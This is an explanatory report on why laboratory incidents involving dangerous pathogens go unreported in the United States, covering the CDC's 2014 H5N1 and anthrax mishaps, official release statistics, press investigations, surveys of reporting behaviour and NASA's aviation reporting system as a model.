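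The CDC found that neither the Federal Select Agent Program's guidance nor that of its own internal select agent office described an unauthorized transfer as something to report as a release. The CDC's influenza staff also had two flow charts showing when to notify management, but both covered only possible exposures, injuries and illness. The newer one dated from May 7, 16 days before the warning from Athens. The team lead and the scientist had completed the required online training, which used scenarios to test them on what to report, but none of the scenarios was similar to this incident.

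More senior staff didn't see the event as urgent either. The branch chief heard about it on June 23 and first wanted to find out which teams had the virus and whether they had handled it safely. The chief and the team lead next discussed it on July 2, the first day both were in the office. The division director thought there was too little information to decide whether to report it, and waited until everyone involved could meet on July 8. They agreed to report the event and did so the next day, after telling the Athens laboratory.

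The CDC attributed the delay primarily to "a lack of sound professional judgment" among those who knew and to insufficient or ambiguous reporting requirements. It argued that even if the virus had not been a select agent, the team lead should have told the branch chief at once that contaminated samples were in circulation, so that others in the branch could stop using them.

Unclear guidance is a good explanation for the failure to tell the regulator. The team lead misunderstood a rule that did not obviously cover the case, and the team lead's training had never mentioned such a case. Senior staff also hesitated, and 16 of the 47 days passed after the branch chief learned of the incident on June 23. If only one person's judgment had been at fault, the report should have followed soon after that date.

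Unclear guidance on what counts as a "release" does not explain why the team lead failed to warn the second team, which went on using the virus for a month without knowing what it contained. The lead did not need to know the legal meaning of the word to see that those colleagues should be told. The lead could also have asked the Responsible Official about the rule. The CDC noted that regulators sometimes discuss an event with that official and decide no Form 3 is needed, so asking would not have committed anyone to a formal report. Clearer guidance would probably have brought an earlier report to the government, but a habit of telling colleagues about any unexpected result would have protected them sooner.

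The CDC was reviewing itself and was a partner in the program whose guidance it criticized, so its conclusions need some outside support. CDC (2014) said in a press statement on August 15 that APHIS's separate investigation had produced many of the same findings. In that statement, the CDC attributed the delay partly to poor awareness of the reporting requirements but did not mention the finding about professional judgment.

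### Smallpox vials in a cold room

On July 1, eight days before the H5N1 report, staff found vials of smallpox virus at the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The vials dated from 1954 and were in a cardboard box in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory's cold storage room, apparently undisturbed for decades. The government flew them to the CDC, where tests showed by mid-July that two of the six vials still contained viable virus.

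Staff cannot report a vial missing if they do not know it exists, and a routine inventory will not reveal it. The CDC began searching its laboratories in July, and in August the White House urged federal agencies that handle dangerous organisms to search theirs. According to CDC's *Next Steps*, the CDC's search covered about 1,000 rooms and more than 8 million samples, and between September 17 and September 30 the agency recorded eight discoveries of select agents outside the areas registered for them. The discoveries totaled 100 vials, some containing the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and botulism.

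The CDC said that all 100 vials had been stored securely and that there was no sign anyone had been exposed. It destroyed some and moved the rest to registered laboratories. The CDC found the vials only when it searched for them, which shows the limits of relying on reports. The proposed Form 6 is meant for discoveries of this kind.

### The inspections and the House hearing

The CDC published its anthrax findings on July 11. It had already closed the bioterrorism laboratory and now closed the influenza laboratory too. Frieden also banned all movement of biological material out of the CDC's BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories. Each laboratory would have to show its practices were safe before it could resume transfers. He called the H5N1 mishap the most distressing of the recent incidents, partly because he had learned of it less than 48 hours earlier, according to *CDC director kept in the dark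 after deadly avian flu strain*.

APHIS inspected the anthrax laboratories from June 23 to July 3 and found that they had failed to meet seven regulatory requirements. The House committee's memo describes anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in an unrestricted hallway, one with the key still in its lock. Some containers were missing until the inspectors found them. Staff had used expired disinfectant and carried samples between laboratories in Ziploc bags. APHIS ordered the two laboratories involved to stop all work with select agents until it reinspected them.

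At the House hearing on July 16, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, held up a Ziploc bag of bacterial plates and asked Frieden to explain. Frieden replied that many of the problems APHIS had listed involved procedures for anthrax that staff believed to be dead. This is a partial defense, since staff had wrongly assumed it was dead. Murphy then asked whether the delay over H5N1 was a cover-up. Frieden said the CDC had found no evidence of one, and that early information pointed to a failure to recognize an emergency. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service, reported these exchanges in *Congress probes lapses at high-containment labs*.

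Others at the hearing wanted changes beyond the CDC. Nancy Kingsbury of GAO pointed out that there were no national standards for high-containment laboratories. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University chemist, proposed cutting the number of select agent laboratories to about 50 and creating an independent regulator. The CDC's internal reforms did not settle whether APHIS could inspect the CDC impartially while running the select agent program jointly with it, a question committee staff had already raised.

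### Which reporting recommendations the CDC adopted

The CDC put one person in charge of laboratory safety, Michael Bell, who reported directly to Frieden. It later planned a permanent post, an associate director for laboratory science and safety. In September 2012, Frieden had already told Fred Upton, the House committee's chairman, that the CDC had designated a senior official to report to the director on safety complaints. According to Morgan (2014), Upton said the new measures sounded very similar and asked why anyone should expect a different result.

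The new post gave staff another senior person to tell about a problem, but it did not tell them which problems to report. The CDC's H5N1 review had more specific recommendations on this:

- training in which events to report and to whom, using scenarios and drills;
- written instructions for reporting in every laboratory;
- a notification policy that covered unauthorized transfers as well as exposures and illness;
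- more staff for the internal select agent office, which had only four people at the main Atlanta campus;
- new federal guidance on how to report events like the H5N1 shipment.

By August 15, the CDC said it was giving influenza staff more training, including on which incidents they must report. It also held meetings where laboratory workers could raise safety concerns. These steps addressed the first recommendation, at least for the influenza laboratories. There is less evidence that the CDC fully carried out the other recommendations, and it is unclear whether the Federal Select Agent Program ever issued the guidance on unauthorized transfers. The rule still does not mention such transfers.

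Frieden also told Congress that more incident reports might be a sign of a healthier safety culture, and that the CDC needed to encourage openness. In the same testimony, he promised action against employees who had caused the incidents, could have prevented them or had failed to report them. Punishing employees for failing to report can support a reporting duty, but if the CDC also punished them for the mistakes they reported, they would have a reason to keep quiet.

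In December 2014, despite the reforms, CDC staff mistakenly sent material that may have contained live Ebola virus from a BSL-4 laboratory to a less protected one. A technician who worked with the material was monitored for symptoms but did not fall ill. The CDC made the mistake public within days.

The anthrax mishap also exposed a weakness in how the government defined an inactivated sample. GAO's 2016 report *High-Containment Laboratories* recommended that the program adopt consistent definitions of inactivation, so that it could learn how often the process failed and whether laboratories were identifying the failures. The current requirement for a validated procedure and a confirming test addresses much of the weakness behind the anthrax mishap, but it would not have helped with the H5N1 mishap, because nobody had tried to inactivate that virus.

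## How many incidents go unreported, and how do we know?

Nobody knows how many laboratory incidents go unreported in the United States. The government counts the reports it receives, 282 in 2024, but has no independent count of accidents to compare them with. Records that journalists and auditors obtained prove that some incidents never reached the regulator. More often, they show that a laboratory told a regulator but nobody told the public. The best reason to think many reports are missing is that staff do not notice some accidents.

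### The official counts

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received no reports of theft, nine of loss and 273 of release. Registered institutions filed 83 of the release reports, and unregistered laboratories filed the rest. Institutions gave 945 people occupational health services, which ranged from monitoring for symptoms to antibiotics.

The program's annual reports allow a comparison with earlier years:

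| Year | Losses | Releases | Releases from registered institutions | Releases from unregistered laboratories | Releases with little or no risk of exposure | People given health services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 193 | 66 | 127 | 8 | 895 |
| 2019 | 13 | 219 | 92 | 127 | 24 | 1,076 |
| 2020 | 13 | 158 | 69 | 89 | 24 | 483 |
| 2021 | 8 | 177 | 71 | 106 | 27 | 576 |
| 2022 | 6 | 170 | 63 | 107 | 27 | 595 |
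| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 | 42 | 945 |

Laboratories also reported 233 releases in 2015, 196 in 2016 and 237 in 2017, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and 215 in 2023, according to a later summary by the program. Over the ten years, they reported 2,071 releases, 95 losses and no thefts.

Nearly all the losses turned out to be record-keeping errors. Of the 13 in 2020, nine were samples that staff had destroyed by mistake, using proper procedures, and four were miscounts, according to the annual *Report to Congress* (2021) from the Departments of Agriculture and of Health and Human Services. The Federal Select Agent Program gave the same two explanations for all eight losses in 2018. In 2024, only one loss was not a record-keeping error, and the institution later found the missing agent.

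Releases rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024. Most of the increase came from unregistered laboratories, which had more opportunities to be exposed. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories of all kinds identified select agents in diagnostic samples 892 times in 2022 and 1,484 times in 2024. Releases at unregistered laboratories equaled 12% of the number of identifications in 2022 and 13% in 2024, so the rise probably reflects more infected patients and animals, with little change in how carefully people worked.

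The trend among registered institutions is harder to interpret because their number has fallen, from 291 in the Federal Select Agent Program in 2015 to 233 in 2021. They filed 26 release reports per 100 institutions in 2018, 37 in 2019, 27 in 2022 and 36 in 2024. Some of that variation is chance, because there are so few reports each year.

The program sees its figures as good news. None of the 273 reported releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and nothing spread between workers or out of a laboratory. The 1,405 releases reported from 2018 to 2024 led to two known illnesses. In 2020, a worker at an unregistered institution caught Q fever, a bacterial infection that investigators traced to contact with infected animals, and recovered after treatment. Another worker fell ill in 2023.

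The program adds that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died because of work with select agents in a regulated laboratory. A University of Chicago scientist died in 2009 of an infection with a weakened plague strain, but the program had excluded that strain from its rules, so the death does not contradict its statement.

### Why the counts cannot settle the question

A laboratory can report an accident only if somebody notices it, and then only if somebody decides to speak up. The number of reports is therefore a product of three quantities:

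reports = events × share noticed × share of noticed events reported

The government knows only how many incidents laboratories report. To estimate how many occur, one has to divide that number by the share of incidents that staff notice and by the share of noticed incidents that get reported. Neither share is known for select agent laboratories.

Registered institutions submitted 83 release reports in 2024. If staff noticed 71% of releases and reported 71% of those they noticed, about 50% of releases would have been reported, and the true number would be about 166. If they noticed 20% and reported half of those, 10% would have been reported, and the true number would be 830. The 83 reports are consistent with either total.

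The larger number, 830 releases in a year, is not absurd. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents, so 830 releases would be one for every 11 of them, and an incident as small as a torn glove can count as a release. The smaller number would be one for every 54 people.

Under this equation, a rise in reports is also ambiguous, because better alarms or a more persuasive safety officer can raise the count as easily as more accidents can. The two lags that delayed the H5N1 report in 2014 correspond to the equation's two shares, since the discovery lag never ends for an event that staff never discover.

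### Signs of missing reports in the government's own figures

The clearest evidence that laboratories once reported very little comes from the program's early years. According to a report to Congress titled *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, the government received 83 reports of all kinds between February 7, 2003 and December 31, 2006, and confirmed only five releases. Coincidentally, registered institutions also had 83 releases in 2024. Twenty-eight of the early reports concerned possible losses, and twelve of those were shipments that had never fully left the sender.

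That is about 21 reports a year. In 2018, registered institutions alone reported 66 releases, three times as many, even though the government had tightened its inspections and the number of institutions was shrinking. Laboratory work did not become several times more dangerous, so most of the difference must come from people noticing more releases, reporting more of them, or learning what the word "release" covered.

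Reporting increased quickly. In a 2012 *Applied Biosafety* article, Robbin Weyant, then head of the CDC's select agent division, and two colleagues, Richard Henkel and Thomas Miller, counted 727 reports of theft, loss or release from 2004 to 2010. At most 83 date from before 2007, which leaves at least 644 for 2007 to 2010, or about 160 a year. The increase shows that reporting can be incomplete for years without the regulator's figures looking odd at the time, but it doesn't show how complete reporting is now.

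One trend in the recent figures suggests that laboratories are not hiding embarrassing incidents from the program. In 2018 the program and the laboratories agreed that 8 of 193 releases, or 4%, had carried little or no risk of exposure. That share rose to 11% in 2019 and has been 15% or 16% in every later year in the table. Laboratories that hid embarrassing incidents would be unlikely to report more and more trivial ones. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the program may also have begun to classify reports differently.

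The causes of reported releases suggest the opposite. In 2020, according to USDA and HHS, registered institutions attributed 19 releases to equipment or mechanical failure, 16 to spills, 13 to faulty protective equipment and 12 to needle-sticks or other cuts. People usually notice such accidents at once. Only three reports involved accidents that leave no visible sign: one failed decontamination and two cases in which staff had not fully killed or removed the agent.

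It seems more likely that laboratories find few invisible accidents than that such accidents are rare. Staff discovered the 2014 H5N1 contamination only because chickens died in another laboratory. An event like this would be missing from a list of reported incidents until something went wrong elsewhere.

Unregistered laboratories may have a more complete record of releases than registered ones. Of their 89 releases in 2020, 84 came from handling an agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Once a test identifies the organism in a patient's sample, the laboratory can work out who was in the room. It must also report the identification, which gives the regulator another way to learn of the release. In 2018, 138 of 193 releases also involved handling outside such equipment, according to figures obtained by Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sues for government records.

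Regulators have no such second route to finding out about incidents at a registered laboratory. Its staff already know which agent they are using, so regulators will not learn from a later test result that someone's glove tore. There is therefore more reason to doubt the count of 83 than the count of 190, although the 83 comes from the institutions with the most training and the closest supervision.

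### What journalists found

In May 2015, Alison Young and Nick Penzenstadler of USA TODAY published the first part of a series, *Inside America's Secretive Biolabs*. With colleagues at sister newspapers, they identified more than 200 US high-containment laboratories and used public records requests to collect thousands of pages of incident reports, inspection records and committee minutes. They described escaped mice, failed protective suits and missing vials, and found that since 2003 regulators had cited more than 100 laboratories working with select agents for serious safety or security failings.

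Figures that the government sent to Congress show that laboratories reported about 1,500 incidents with select agents to regulators from 2006 to 2013. In more than 800 cases workers received medical treatment or evaluation, and 15 people contracted infections. Because laboratories had reported all of these incidents, the figures don't prove underreporting, although readers often cite them as proof. The incidents had been reported to regulators but not publicized.

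Secrecy was partly deliberate. The 2002 act that created the reporting duty exempts the notices from freedom-of-information requests, to avoid revealing where dangerous agents are. The public could not easily see even the totals until June 30, 2016, when the Federal Select Agent Program released its first public annual report, 13 years after the program began and a year after the USA TODAY series. The annual reports still do not name the laboratories that had accidents.

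Some later work used the other federal reporting requirement, which comes with NIH funding, because its reports are open to records requests. Young and Jessica Blake reported for ProPublica in August 2020 that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had told NIH of 28 incidents with genetically engineered organisms between January 2015 and June 2020. Six involved coronaviruses made in the laboratory. These incidents, too, had been reported without the public hearing about them, and the university withheld details such as the names of the viruses.

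Mara Hvistendahl of The Intercept published an investigation in November 2022 using more than 5,500 pages of NIH documents she had obtained. In one case, from 2016, a graduate student at Washington University in St. Louis pricked her finger while injecting mice with an engineered strain of chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. She saw no blood, washed her hands and told nobody. Four days later she had a fever, and she tested positive for the virus, so the incident was reported only because she fell ill.

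This case is the most informative of those from NIH's files because it shows how an accident goes uncounted. Most needle-sticks do not cause an infection, and a student who did the same and stayed healthy would have left no record for a journalist to request.

The best-documented case of an institution failing to tell the government about an incident happened at Texas A&M University in 2006. That February, a worker became infected with *Brucella*, then a select agent, while cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to airborne bacteria. The university learned of the diagnosis within months but did not report it. The Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, uncovered the infection through the state's public records law, and the university notified the CDC in April 2007. Blood tests also suggested that three other workers had been exposed to Q fever, which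 the university had not reported either. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

The infection occurred during the period for which the government told Congress about 83 reports, but the notice came after that period ended. An outside group with a small budget found the infection, which the regulator's inspections had missed.

Records requests can find only what somebody wrote down. They are good at showing that a laboratory kept an incident from the public, and sometimes that it recorded one internally without telling the regulator, but they cannot reveal an accident that a worker kept to herself. Because of this, and because journalists choose the most striking cases, press investigations cannot be used to calculate a rate of underreporting or to test an existing estimate.

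### Accidents that nobody noticed

Laboratories are especially likely to miss failed inactivation, the kind of accident the CDC feared in its 2014 anthrax mishap. GAO tried to count the cases for its 2016 report.

The program told GAO that it knew of 10 such incidents from 2003 to 2015. GAO searched further and identified another 11, so the program had recognized fewer than half of the 21 known cases. GAO concluded that the total was unknown.

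One reason was that the reporting form did not ask laboratories whether an incident involved failed inactivation. Some of the missing cases had therefore been reported but not classified as inactivation failures. Either way, the regulator could not tell how often a method of killing anthrax failed, and so could not warn laboratories about which methods were unreliable.

The largest known case came to light in May 2015, when a private laboratory in Maryland notified the CDC that a sample of supposedly dead anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, could still grow. Dugway had irradiated the spores and found no survivors when it tested them before shipping. The Defense Department then tested the 33 batches Dugway still held and found live spores in 17.

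Dugway had been inadvertently shipping live anthrax for more than a decade. By July 2015 the Defense Department had traced shipments to 86 laboratories in the United States and abroad, and the count more than doubled as it followed samples that recipients had passed on. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 463 transfers of select agents in 2015, compared with 253 to 260 in each of the next three years. To explain the higher number, it later cited an inadvertent shipment of live anthrax by an unnamed institution, almost certainly Dugway. The program had told unregistered recipients to send their samples to registered laboratories for testing or destruction, which added to the transfers.

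Dugway's shipments were not legally reported late, because the duty to report begins on discovery and the Maryland laboratory reported the problem promptly. The rule worked as written, but for ten years it brought none of the shipments to light because everyone involved believed the samples were dead. If each shipment counts as one event, the true number of events in those years was far higher than the official figures.

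A similar leak went undetected at the Tulane National Primate Research Center in Louisiana. In November 2014, monkeys in its outdoor breeding colony fell ill with melioidosis, a serious disease caused by a soil bacterium on the select agent list. The monkeys had not been used in any experiment with the bacterium, and federal investigators concluded that workers had probably carried it out of a laboratory on their clothing. Nobody had noticed a spill or a torn suit, so the sick monkeys were the first sign of the leak.

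Inspections are meant to catch some of the incidents that reports miss, but GAO has doubts about them too. In 2017 it found that the program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because both of its parent agencies run their own laboratories, and that its inspections might not concentrate on the riskiest activities. A House subcommittee held a hearing on these concerns when the program oversaw 276 registered laboratories. GAO's findings weaken the argument that inspectors would have found unreported accidents, though they don't prove that inspectors missed any.

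### What studies of laboratory infections add

Researchers have tried to count laboratory infections without relying on official reports. In 1951 the microbiologists S. Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike sent a questionnaire to about 5,000 American laboratories and collected reports of 1,342 infections, only a third of which had appeared in the scientific literature. By 1976 Pike had extended the collection to 3,921 cases from around the world, and he could link fewer than one in five to a known accident. In the rest, people had worked with the organism, been near it, or fallen ill with no identified exposure.

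In Pike's cases, four out of five infected workers could not point to an accident. This is the best available hint about the share of incidents that people notice, and it suggests that many exposures go unnoticed. The laboratories of that era often had no safety cabinets, though, and staff routinely sucked liquids into pipettes by mouth. Modern equipment prevents many of the unnoticed exposures behind those infections. Some infected workers may also have had an accident and preferred not to say so.

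The most useful figure for how often people report incidents they notice comes from hospitals. Martin Makary and colleagues surveyed 699 surgeons in training at 17 medical centers for the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2007). Among those who had pricked themselves with a needle, 51% had not reported the most recent injury to an employee health service. Surgeons in training differ from laboratory scientists in many ways. For example, they work long shifts, and needle-sticks are common enough in surgery to seem routine. But a needle-stick is also among the most obvious accidents, and half still went unreported at institutions with a clear reporting procedure.

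Multiplying the two figures, about 20% noticed and 49% reported, gives almost exactly the 10% in the pessimistic example above. This shows that such a rate is possible, but the studies don't support 10% as an estimate for select agent laboratories, because one figure comes from the mid-20th century and the other from operating rooms.

Published case reports are a poor guide to how many laboratory infections occur. A review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues in *The Lancet Microbe* (2024) found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories worldwide between 2000 and 2021, or about 14 a year across all pathogens. Henkel, Miller and Weyant counted 11 infections in U.S. select agent notices from 2004 to 2010. Select agents account for a small part of the world's laboratory work, so the scientific literature must be missing many infections, and a mandatory system, though incomplete, catches more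 of them than journals do.

Canada runs the most similar national system. Since December 2015 it has required licensed laboratories to report exposures to a wide range of human pathogens, including common ones such as *Salmonella*, and its public health agency publishes a yearly analysis of the incidents, their causes and the people involved. In 2020, laboratories operating under roughly 1,000 active licences reported about 40 exposure incidents affecting fewer than 60 people.

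That is about four incidents for every 100 Canadian licences, against 36 release reports for every 100 registered institutions in the United States in 2024. Many Canadian licences cover teaching or diagnostic laboratories that handle only moderately dangerous organisms, while the American program covers institutions that concentrate on the most dangerous ones. The American figure also includes releases with little risk of exposure. The difference therefore doesn't show that American laboratories are nine times as accident-prone, or that Canadian ones hide most of their accidents. Turning either count into an accident rate would require knowing how many hours people spend working with dangerous agents, and neither country collects that information in a form that would allow the comparison.

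Canada's figures show that a government can publish useful detail about incidents without naming the laboratories. The American reports to Congress group causes into about ten categories, and the annual public summaries often mention only the most common one or two.

### How well the claim of underreporting holds up

The program's strongest argument is that severe infections are hard to hide. Someone infected with plague or Ebola goes to a hospital, which must tell the government once it identifies the organism. If registered laboratories were concealing hundreds of serious exposures a year, some would lead to illnesses that hospitals would report. There were two known illnesses in seven years, so a large number of hidden severe infections is unlikely.

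This works less well for mild infections. Q fever and brucellosis can look like flu, and a doctor who doesn't know where the patient works may not test for them. It also provides little information about exposures that infected no one. The low number of illnesses suggests that the equipment, vaccines and early treatment work, but they would work equally well for unreported exposures, except where treatment depends on the report.

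Inspectors find few compliance problems, but this is weaker evidence that few incidents go unreported, as the Texas A&M case and the 11 additional incidents found by GAO show.

Critics sometimes overstate how often laboratories hide incidents. Much of what they cite, including most of the USA TODAY and ProPublica material, concerns incidents that laboratories did report. Dugway and Tulane failed to detect their problems, which more honesty would not have fixed. Texas A&M clearly knew and did not report, but that was almost 20 years ago, and reports became several times more frequent soon afterward. There is no comparably documented recent case of a registered laboratory deliberately withholding a serious select agent incident. Such cases may be rare, or nobody may have found them.

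Reporting rates seem to differ by type of event. Laboratories probably now report nearly all infections that a doctor identifies as caused by a select agent. Given the hospital survey, they may report about half of needle-sticks, spills and torn gloves, though the true figure could be well above or below that. Official counts of contamination and failed inactivation are nearly useless for estimating frequency, since GAO doubled the number of known cases simply by looking. The rule doesn't cover near misses, so their absence from the counts isn't underreporting.

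Better estimates are possible. An anonymous survey of the roughly 9,000 people approved to handle select agents could ask how many exposures they had in the past year and how many they reported. Auditors could compare an institution's occupational health records, glove-failure logs and alarm records with the forms it sent to the government. The survey would miss exposures that workers never noticed, and the audit would miss incidents that nobody recorded. Together they would still give an estimate of at least one of the two unknown shares, which 20 years of counting reports has not done.

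## Why do people fail to report, and what has made them report more?

Laboratory workers fail to report incidents for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Most of the useful surveys cover hospital staff, not workers in pathogen laboratories. They suggest that lack of time and a belief that the injury was harmless stop at least as many people from reporting as fear of punishment does. The systems that have received many reports make reporting easy and protect the person who reports, but it is hard to show which of their features led to the reports.

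### Why people stay silent

Some incidents go unreported, or are reported days late, because nobody notices them when they happen. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) examines written descriptions of 70 exposures. Those that arose from faulty procedure often happened when staff handled a culture on an open bench without knowing how dangerous the organism was. Staff could recognize the exposure only after a test identified the organism, so penalties for not reporting and protections for people who report could not have prompted an earlier report.

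An unclear rule can keep people from reporting an incident they have noticed, and one contributed to a 47-day delay in reporting the CDC's H5N1 mishap. But people who know the rule often fail to report too. *Assessment of adherence behaviors for the self-reporting of occupational exposure* surveyed 548 registered nurses, all of whom had at some time injured themselves with a needle or another sharp object. Although 83% knew that they had to report accidents, only 80 nurses (15%) said they reported every exposure to blood or body fluids. Another 189 said they reported none, but that figure probably overstates the problem, because 187 nurses said they had never had such an exposure and may have had nothing to report. Even without the 189, only 22% of the remaining nurses said they always reported.

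The most direct evidence on why people don't report comes from *Needlestick and Sharp Injury Among Dental Instrument Reprocessing Personnel*, a survey in China of people who clean and sterilize dental instruments. Of the 421 who had injured themselves in the past year, 54 had not reported it. Of those 54, 28 said they were too busy, 22 thought the risk was low, and 21 found the procedure complicated, with some giving more than one reason. A shorter form would make reporting easier for those who were too busy or found the procedure complicated.

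Laboratory workers seem to underreport accidents much as hospital workers do. At a Brazilian institute, *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared the accidents that workers described in a questionnaire with the official records. Workers described 29 accidents, 13 of which (45%) had no official report. Five of the 29 were scratches, but the official records contained no scratches. These numbers are small, but the Federal Select Agent Program lists a scratch from an infected animal among its standard examples of a release.

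Fear of blame is harder to measure, because someone who is afraid to admit an accident may not admit the fear either. There is little direct evidence of it from pathogen laboratories, but there are good reasons to expect it. The CDC director responded to the 2014 mishaps by threatening discipline and banning transfers, and this response also affected laboratories that had done nothing wrong. Staff there that summer saw that one report can halt the work of hundreds of colleagues.

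Institutions also have a reason to keep incidents quiet, which is to avoid publicity, and Canadian figures provide weak evidence that this affects reporting. From 2016 to 2023, according to Tran and colleagues, private companies reported an average of 11.5 exposure incidents a year per 1,000 licences, while universities and hospitals each reported about 107. Companies may do safer work or have fewer people working under each licence. But in 2024, the incidents companies reported affected an average of four people each, compared with fewer than two across all sectors, as we would expect if companies reported mainly their larger incidents. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that more people may have been working on the task or nearby. The difference could also be due to chance, because the number of company incidents is so small.

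People are also said to stop reporting when nobody responds. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and none of the three main reasons in the dental survey concerned the response. There is better evidence that people report when they expect a report to do some good. *Sharp injuries*, a survey at a provincial teaching hospital in China, covered 130 health workers whose injuries had exposed them to blood. When the patient had hepatitis B, 33 of 45 workers reported the injury. When nobody knew whether the patient was infected, only 6 of 80 did. The American surgeons in training left half of their needle-sticks unreported overall, but only 16% when the patient was at high risk of carrying an infection.

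This is sensible for the injured person but bad for everyone else. When the patient's status is unknown, reporting the injury could prompt a test that determines it.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one-time questionnaires, so it shows which people report but cannot prove why. Some of the studies are weak even for surveys of this kind. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, a systematic review, gave a low certainty rating to one early survey of 368 environmental-service workers at five Baltimore hospitals.

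### A simple model of the decision

Someone who has noticed an incident can be thought of as comparing two sums. The person reports if

C < p × S + B

Here C is the burden of reporting, including the time it takes, the blame and any interruption to work; p is the chance that the event will come to light anyway; S is the penalty for having kept quiet; and B is the good the person expects the report to do, for themselves or for others.

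Suppose a technician pricks her finger through a glove. The numbers in this example are invented. She rates the downside of reporting at 20 points: 2 for the paperwork, 8 for the blame and 10 for a week's halt to her group's experiments. She thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will find out anyway, and she rates the downside of being caught hiding it at 100 points. She values the good the report would do at 4. Her reasons to report add up to 5% × 100 + 4 = 9 points, which is less than 20, so she says nothing.

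| Policy (invented numbers) | C | p × S + B | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 5 + 4 = 9 | No |
| Halve the paperwork | 19 | 5 + 4 = 9 | No |
| Double the penalty for silence | 20 | 10 + 4 = 14 | No |
| Cut the blame for honest mistakes from 8 to 1 | 13 | 5 + 4 = 9 | No |
| Cut the blame and also act visibly on each report, raising B to 12 | 13 | 5 + 12 = 17 | Yes |
| Cut the blame and also shorten the halt, from 10 points to 3 | 6 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Yes |
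| Compare glove and health records with reports, raising p to 20% | 20 | 20 + 4 = 24 | Yes |

Other policies would succeed with different numbers. But a penalty for silence generally does little when the chance of discovery is low, because the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by that chance. Doubling fines therefore changes very little if the regulator never looks for hidden incidents.

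Detection also makes blame a weaker reason to keep quiet, an effect the table leaves out. If the accident is going to come out anyway, the technician will be blamed whether or not she reports it. Keeping quiet lets her escape 95% of the expected blame if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only 10% if the chance is 90%. This may be why laboratories seem to report nearly all serious infections that doctors identify, while many needle-sticks go unreported.

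Most reasons people fail to report correspond to a term in the model. Long forms, blame and stopped work raise C. B is close to zero for someone who thinks the injury is trivial or expects no response. S disappears for someone who misunderstands the rule and so expects no penalty for silence. The model doesn't cover unnoticed events, because nobody decides whether to report them.

After a worker decides to report an incident, the institution decides whether to report it too, and it faces different risks: bad publicity, an inspection or a suspended registration. Protecting the technician from blame therefore does not address a Responsible Official's worry about the university's reputation.

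### Aviation: a recipient that cannot punish

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. They had told their company, but no system existed for sharing the warning with other airlines, according to NASA's (2021) history of the reporting system that followed.

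The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them, started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that the program would work much better if someone else received the reports. That August it signed an agreement with NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA pays for it and provides the immunity.

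Anyone can send NASA a report, on paper or online, including pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants, and mechanics. It may describe something that went wrong or a hazard, such as a confusing approach procedure. Each form has an identification strip with the reporter's details, which NASA's analysts can use to call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.

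The analysts also remove anything in the report that could identify the reporter or other people involved. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA after removing the names. NASA publishes lessons from the reports and puts the edited accounts in a public database. But it passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

The FAA has committed not to ask NASA for anything that would identify a reporter, and a federal regulation bars it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. In 2021 the FAA said there had been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

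The immunity is narrower than people often suppose. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller, it can still investigate and record a finding against the pilot. It will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all four of these conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot lacks the necessary competence;
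- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These terms give pilots a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace and does not know whether anyone noticed. Filing takes little effort, and NASA will not tell the FAA who filed. If the FAA finds out another way, the stamped strip protects the pilot from a suspension. In the model's terms, the penalty for silence is the loss of that protection. The 10-day limit adds to the incentive because pilots usually have to decide before they know whether they have been caught.

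NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives 106,087 reports for 2023, about 408 every working day, and almost 2.07 million since the system began. *CALLBACK*, its newsletter, puts the total at more than 2.3 million by the system's fiftieth anniversary in April 2026, with more than 10,000 arriving in a typical month.

### How far the aviation numbers prove the design works

The volume shows that many people will report to a body they trust, but not which feature persuades them. The neutral recipient, the removal of names and the waiver of penalties have operated together almost from the beginning, and there is no comparison group of pilots who had one without the others. The importance of immunity from penalties was already disputed in 1979, when a proposal to change it led to hearings in the House of Representatives. Opponents argued that removing it would harm safety by cutting off information.

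Some of the growth also has more ordinary causes. Online forms are easier to use than paper ones, and more flights mean more incidents. Airlines can also send copies of reports from their internal systems straight to NASA, so a pilot's report to the airline may become a NASA report without a separate decision to file one.

NASA called the 2023 surge in reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but the surge also followed the recovery of air travel after the pandemic. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, so they cannot be used to measure how often a given hazard occurs.

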